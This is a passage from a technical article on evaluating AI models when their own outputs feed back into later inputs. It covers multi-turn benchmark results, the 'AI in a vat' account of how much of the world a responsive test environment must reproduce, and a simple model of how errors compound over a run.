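|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99 | 96 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 65 | 71 |
| Search | 65 | 46 | 62 | 57 |
| Software repair | 86 | 80 | 82 | 80 |

Explaining a problem gradually now lowers scores only slightly in school mathematics. In the 2025 study, by contrast, GPT-4.1's score on problems from the same collection fell from 91.7 to 70.7 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because that study usually split a problem into more pieces. Switching tasks is harder, partly because the model has to ignore some of the earlier conversation and keep the rest. The samples are small, with 50 software tasks and 100 search questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

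Some of the worst results have disappeared in newer versions. GPT-5.1 scored 72 per cent on software repair with one prompt and zero when all three kinds of change occurred, because it tended to use up its allowance of tool calls exploring the code. GPT-5.5 lost only six points. Reminders still helped GPT-5.5 on database queries after a task switch, where its accuracy rose from 65 to about 75 per cent when the software restated everything the user currently wanted at each turn. It reached 80 per cent with one prompt.

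In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested assistants that search for documents and found a smaller average loss of 11.7 per cent across ten models and seven retrieval methods. The gap between good and bad runs grew by 47 per cent. Losses varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100, whereas 5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores, lost 5.4.

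Handa and Azad's figures also show how opposite effects can hide each other. Averaged over the retrieval methods, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered the score by 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several turns raised it by 0.6. Each turn brought a new search, which could find documents that earlier searches had missed. But when both kinds of run had found all the relevant documents, the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower. They also counted the best answer in each conversation rather than the last, which gave conversations extra chances to score well.

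In programming, a model's earlier code becomes the input to its next edit. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, the code for 40 to 73 per cent of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it. This resembles the worst case in imitation learning, where the learner never recovers from a mistake. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so current ones may do better.

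Together, the 2026 studies suggest that gradual explanation now does less harm, most clearly in mathematics and programming, and that thinking can remove self-conditioning on simple repetitive work. Performance still drops when users change their goals or when the model must combine evidence from different turns.

### What a responsive test must reproduce

A tester who wants to include feedback needs an environment that responds to the system. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) work out how much of the real world such an environment must contain. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer supplies a brain with all its sensations, and the brain can't tell that it is in a vat.

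The test environment only needs to reproduce the real environment's interface, E(x₁,…,xₙ | y₁,…,yₙ₋₁), for every output sequence the system might produce. If it does this exactly, no system, however capable, can distinguish it from the real environment. A test for a household robot needn't simulate atoms or distant cities if they make no difference to what the robot senses. A replayed recording doesn't reproduce the interface, because it supplies the same input sequence whatever the system does.

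The designer can build the environment as a transducer, the kind of machine with memory described earlier, and then reduce its memory. Two memory states can be merged if, whatever the system outputs, they give the same probabilities for the next input and for moving to each group of merged states. For example, the designer of a simulated web doesn't need to distinguish two bloggers who copy an assistant's answers in the same way. Merging never changes the interface, but it doesn't always produce the smallest possible environment.

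A small example shows what can remain. Suppose the system puts a coin in neither, either or both of two boxes, and may then open one box before the test ends. The environment needs four memory states for the contents: neither, left, right and both. No two behave alike, so none can be merged. But we can calculate the results for "both" as

left + right − neither.

The probability of finding a coin is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for the left box and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for the right box, so three states are enough if the designer allows negative weights. Rosas and colleagues prove that, with such weights, a finite environment can always be reduced to the smallest possible number of states. The probabilities of the inputs stay correct, but the memory no longer describes a possible state of the world. A tester can't ask what was in the boxes when the weight on "neither" is −1, or simulate the hidden events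 that led to a result.

Whether to favour efficiency or interpretability in the design depends on what the tester wants to learn. A tester running millions of tests may accept negative weights to save memory. To study what an agent could learn about its surroundings, a tester can instead group all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future, which gives the smallest environment whose memory contains only information from the past.

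A tester investigating an accident may want to run the environment backwards from the bad outcome to find the step where things went wrong. A transducer allows this only if, once the tester knows a memory state and the system output that led to it, the system's other outputs give no further information about the previous state. No single design is best for all these purposes.

These results assume that the designer knows E. In practice the designer has to estimate it, and any errors in the estimate carry over to the test environment. If people respond to the policy itself, the designer also needs a different environment for each policy.

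### Where fixed tests are enough

Tests on fixed inputs can be enough to predict a frozen model's behaviour even under feedback, if the only feedback is the model's own transcript and the tests include the kinds of transcript it will produce.

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous output was wrong. Let e₀ be the error rate after a correct output and e₁ the rate after an error. In a long run, the share of wrong outputs q must satisfy q = (1 − q)e₀ + q e₁, so

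q = e₀ / (1 − e₁ + e₀).

With e₀ = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Error rate after an error, e₁ | Long-run error rate, q |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 50% |

A benchmark with clean histories measures only e₀ and would give all four systems the same score. A tester can also measure e₁ on fixed inputs by planting errors in the histories, as Sinha and colleagues did, preferably errors copied from the model's real transcripts. The tester can then let the system run freely and compare its error rate with q. If the two agree, fixed tests are enough for that task.

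If the system does worse than predicted, older errors may also matter, or the environment may be responding to the system's outputs. Running the same conversations with two kinds of simulated user can separate these explanations. One user follows a script, so the model's replies affect its later inputs only by staying in the transcript. The other reacts to what the model says, so any extra loss in performance comes from feedback through the user. Most of the conversations in Tack and colleagues' study followed a script, and Laban suspects that real users would cause larger losses than simulated ones.

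Researchers need to test more systems both ways to decide whether a fixed test ranks them correctly. With 30 planners instead of eight, the interval around a correlation of 0.90 would narrow to roughly 0.80 to 0.95. Researchers should also report the correlation among the best planners, since a test that only identifies the weak ones doesn't help a developer decide which to release.
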